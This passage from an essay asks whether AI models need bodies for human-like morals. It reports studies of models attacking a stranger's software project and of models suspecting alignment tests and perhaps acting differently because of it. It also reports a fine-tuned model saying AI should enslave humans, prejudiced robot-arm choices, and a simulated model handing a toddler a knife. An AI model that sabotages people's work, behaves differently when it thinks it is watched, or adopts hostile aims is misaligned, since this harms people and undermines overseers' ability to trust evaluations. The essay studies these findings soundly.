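Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often than it did, while OpenAI's models attacked more with each version. Both trends are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they attacked less. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real. Still, having a body can't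 explain why attack rates ranged from 0% to 60% across the eight models, since none of them has one.

Other researchers have found milder forms of this gap. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two studies in which models' decisions did not match the moral positions they had stated.

People with ordinary bodies show the same kind of gap. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a short talk in another building, along a route that passed a man slumped in a doorway. Some hurried past him on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan. Of the students who had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late.

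People also reason their way to convenient conclusions. In 1997 Batson's group let people decide whether they or a stranger would get the more pleasant of two tasks, and offered them a coin to flip. About nine in ten of those who flipped it gave themselves the better task, though a fair coin would have given it to about half. Both experiments show that having a body doesn't guarantee that people act on their moral judgements, although neither involved anything as bad as attacking a stranger's software project. Mythos 5's excuses may even be one of its more human-like features, but they are still unsafe for humans.

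### Robots run by language models

When a language model controls a robot, it has usually learned how people judge things long before it gets the body. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, for example, start from general Gemini models that have learned from text and images. Engineers then train them on robot movements, many recorded while a person steered the robot. One model plans the task, and another turns the plan and the camera images into movement. Kadambi and colleagues note that tests of the models' embodied reasoning had covered only how they interact with the outside world.

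Google DeepMind uses a benchmark called ASIMOV, which Pierre Sermanet and colleagues introduced in 2025, to check whether such models recognise dangerous requests. The researchers used hospital injury reports and computer-generated images of hazardous scenes to create questions about what a robot should not do. The best models agreed with people's answers 84.3% of the time when given an automatically generated "constitution" of written rules. A later version adds videos and questions about physical limits, such as how much weight a gripper can hold.

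These are mainly tests of judgement, and when Mythos 5 did something wrong, it could often judge correctly that the action was wrong. A robot could also score highly on ASIMOV and still do harm because it misread the situation. The Claude model that brought a toddler a knife in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulation had nearly always behaved well in writing.

Some language models make poor judgements even when they only answer questions in writing. In 2025 Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues asked several models how a robot should treat different people and which tasks it could acceptably do. Models approved of taking away a person's mobility aid, and some accepted using a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. One suggested that a robot should show disgust towards people it knew to be Christian, Muslim or Jewish. In 2022 Hundt and other colleagues had found similar prejudice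 in the actions of a simulated robot arm, which used a model trained on images and captions from the internet. When told to put "the criminal" in a box, the arm chose blocks showing Black men's faces about 10% more often than blocks showing white men's, though a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal.

This kind of prejudice is human-like, and the models presumably learned it from what people had written and posted. It showed in what the models did with the simulated arm, but having the arm did not cause it.

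No published study seems to have compared a model's values before and after it learned through a body. Researchers could do so by giving one copy of a model months of trial-and-error learning in a robot that can be damaged. A second copy would get the same amount of training on something unrelated, and a third would get no further training. All three would then face choices in which helping someone required a sacrifice.

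The second copy is essential because narrow training can change a model's values even when the training has nothing to do with bodies. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards the model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. If a robot's values changed after a year in a kitchen, the cause might likewise be narrow training rather than having a body.

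### Whether models borrow our bodies

A supporter of embodiment can reply that language models are not really a test case, because the people who wrote their training text had felt pain, hunger and fear, and a model may acquire the results of that experience second-hand. Xu and colleagues mention a version of this idea in which language substitutes for a body, much as blind people learn about colour from what others say. *Language writ large* similarly suggests that some of the apparent depth of models' answers comes from constraints built into human language at scale.

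The reply is convincing as an account of where models got their concepts. Wu and colleagues made a model's concepts more human-like by training it on reports by people with bodies. But the people whose writing models learn from also had inherited instincts, parents and laws, so learning from them gives no reason to credit their bodies in particular.

Human writing also expresses all kinds of values, including those of saints and torturers. A model trained to predict this writing could imitate either, and developers use further training to favour one sort of character. Betley's experiment shows that different training can easily bring out another. Learning about bodily experience from human writing may help a model understand why a broken hip is terrible without necessarily making it care.

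Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without descriptions of pain, hunger, illness and touch. If the second model's moral judgements were much less human-like, that would give some support to the idea that language models borrow embodiment from human writing. The result would be hard to interpret, because deleting every mention of pain would also delete much of what people have written about why cruelty is wrong.

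The necessity claim is false if it means that an agent must have a body of its own to make human-like moral judgements, because models without bodies agree with people about ordinary cases nearly as often as people agree with each other. Whether an agent needs a body to have human-like values is less settled. Models have fairly coherent preferences, which Heylighen would call acquired, but nobody has shown that these reliably guide a model's conduct when it doesn't suspect a test. A defender of the necessity claim who insists on that standard should apply it to humans as well, and the theology students who were running late would not have met it.

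If the claim requires only that someone with a body contributed to the agent's values, no model trained on human writing could refute it. That would take an agent that developed human-like values without human text, human ratings or a reward that humans designed to produce those values, and nobody has built one.
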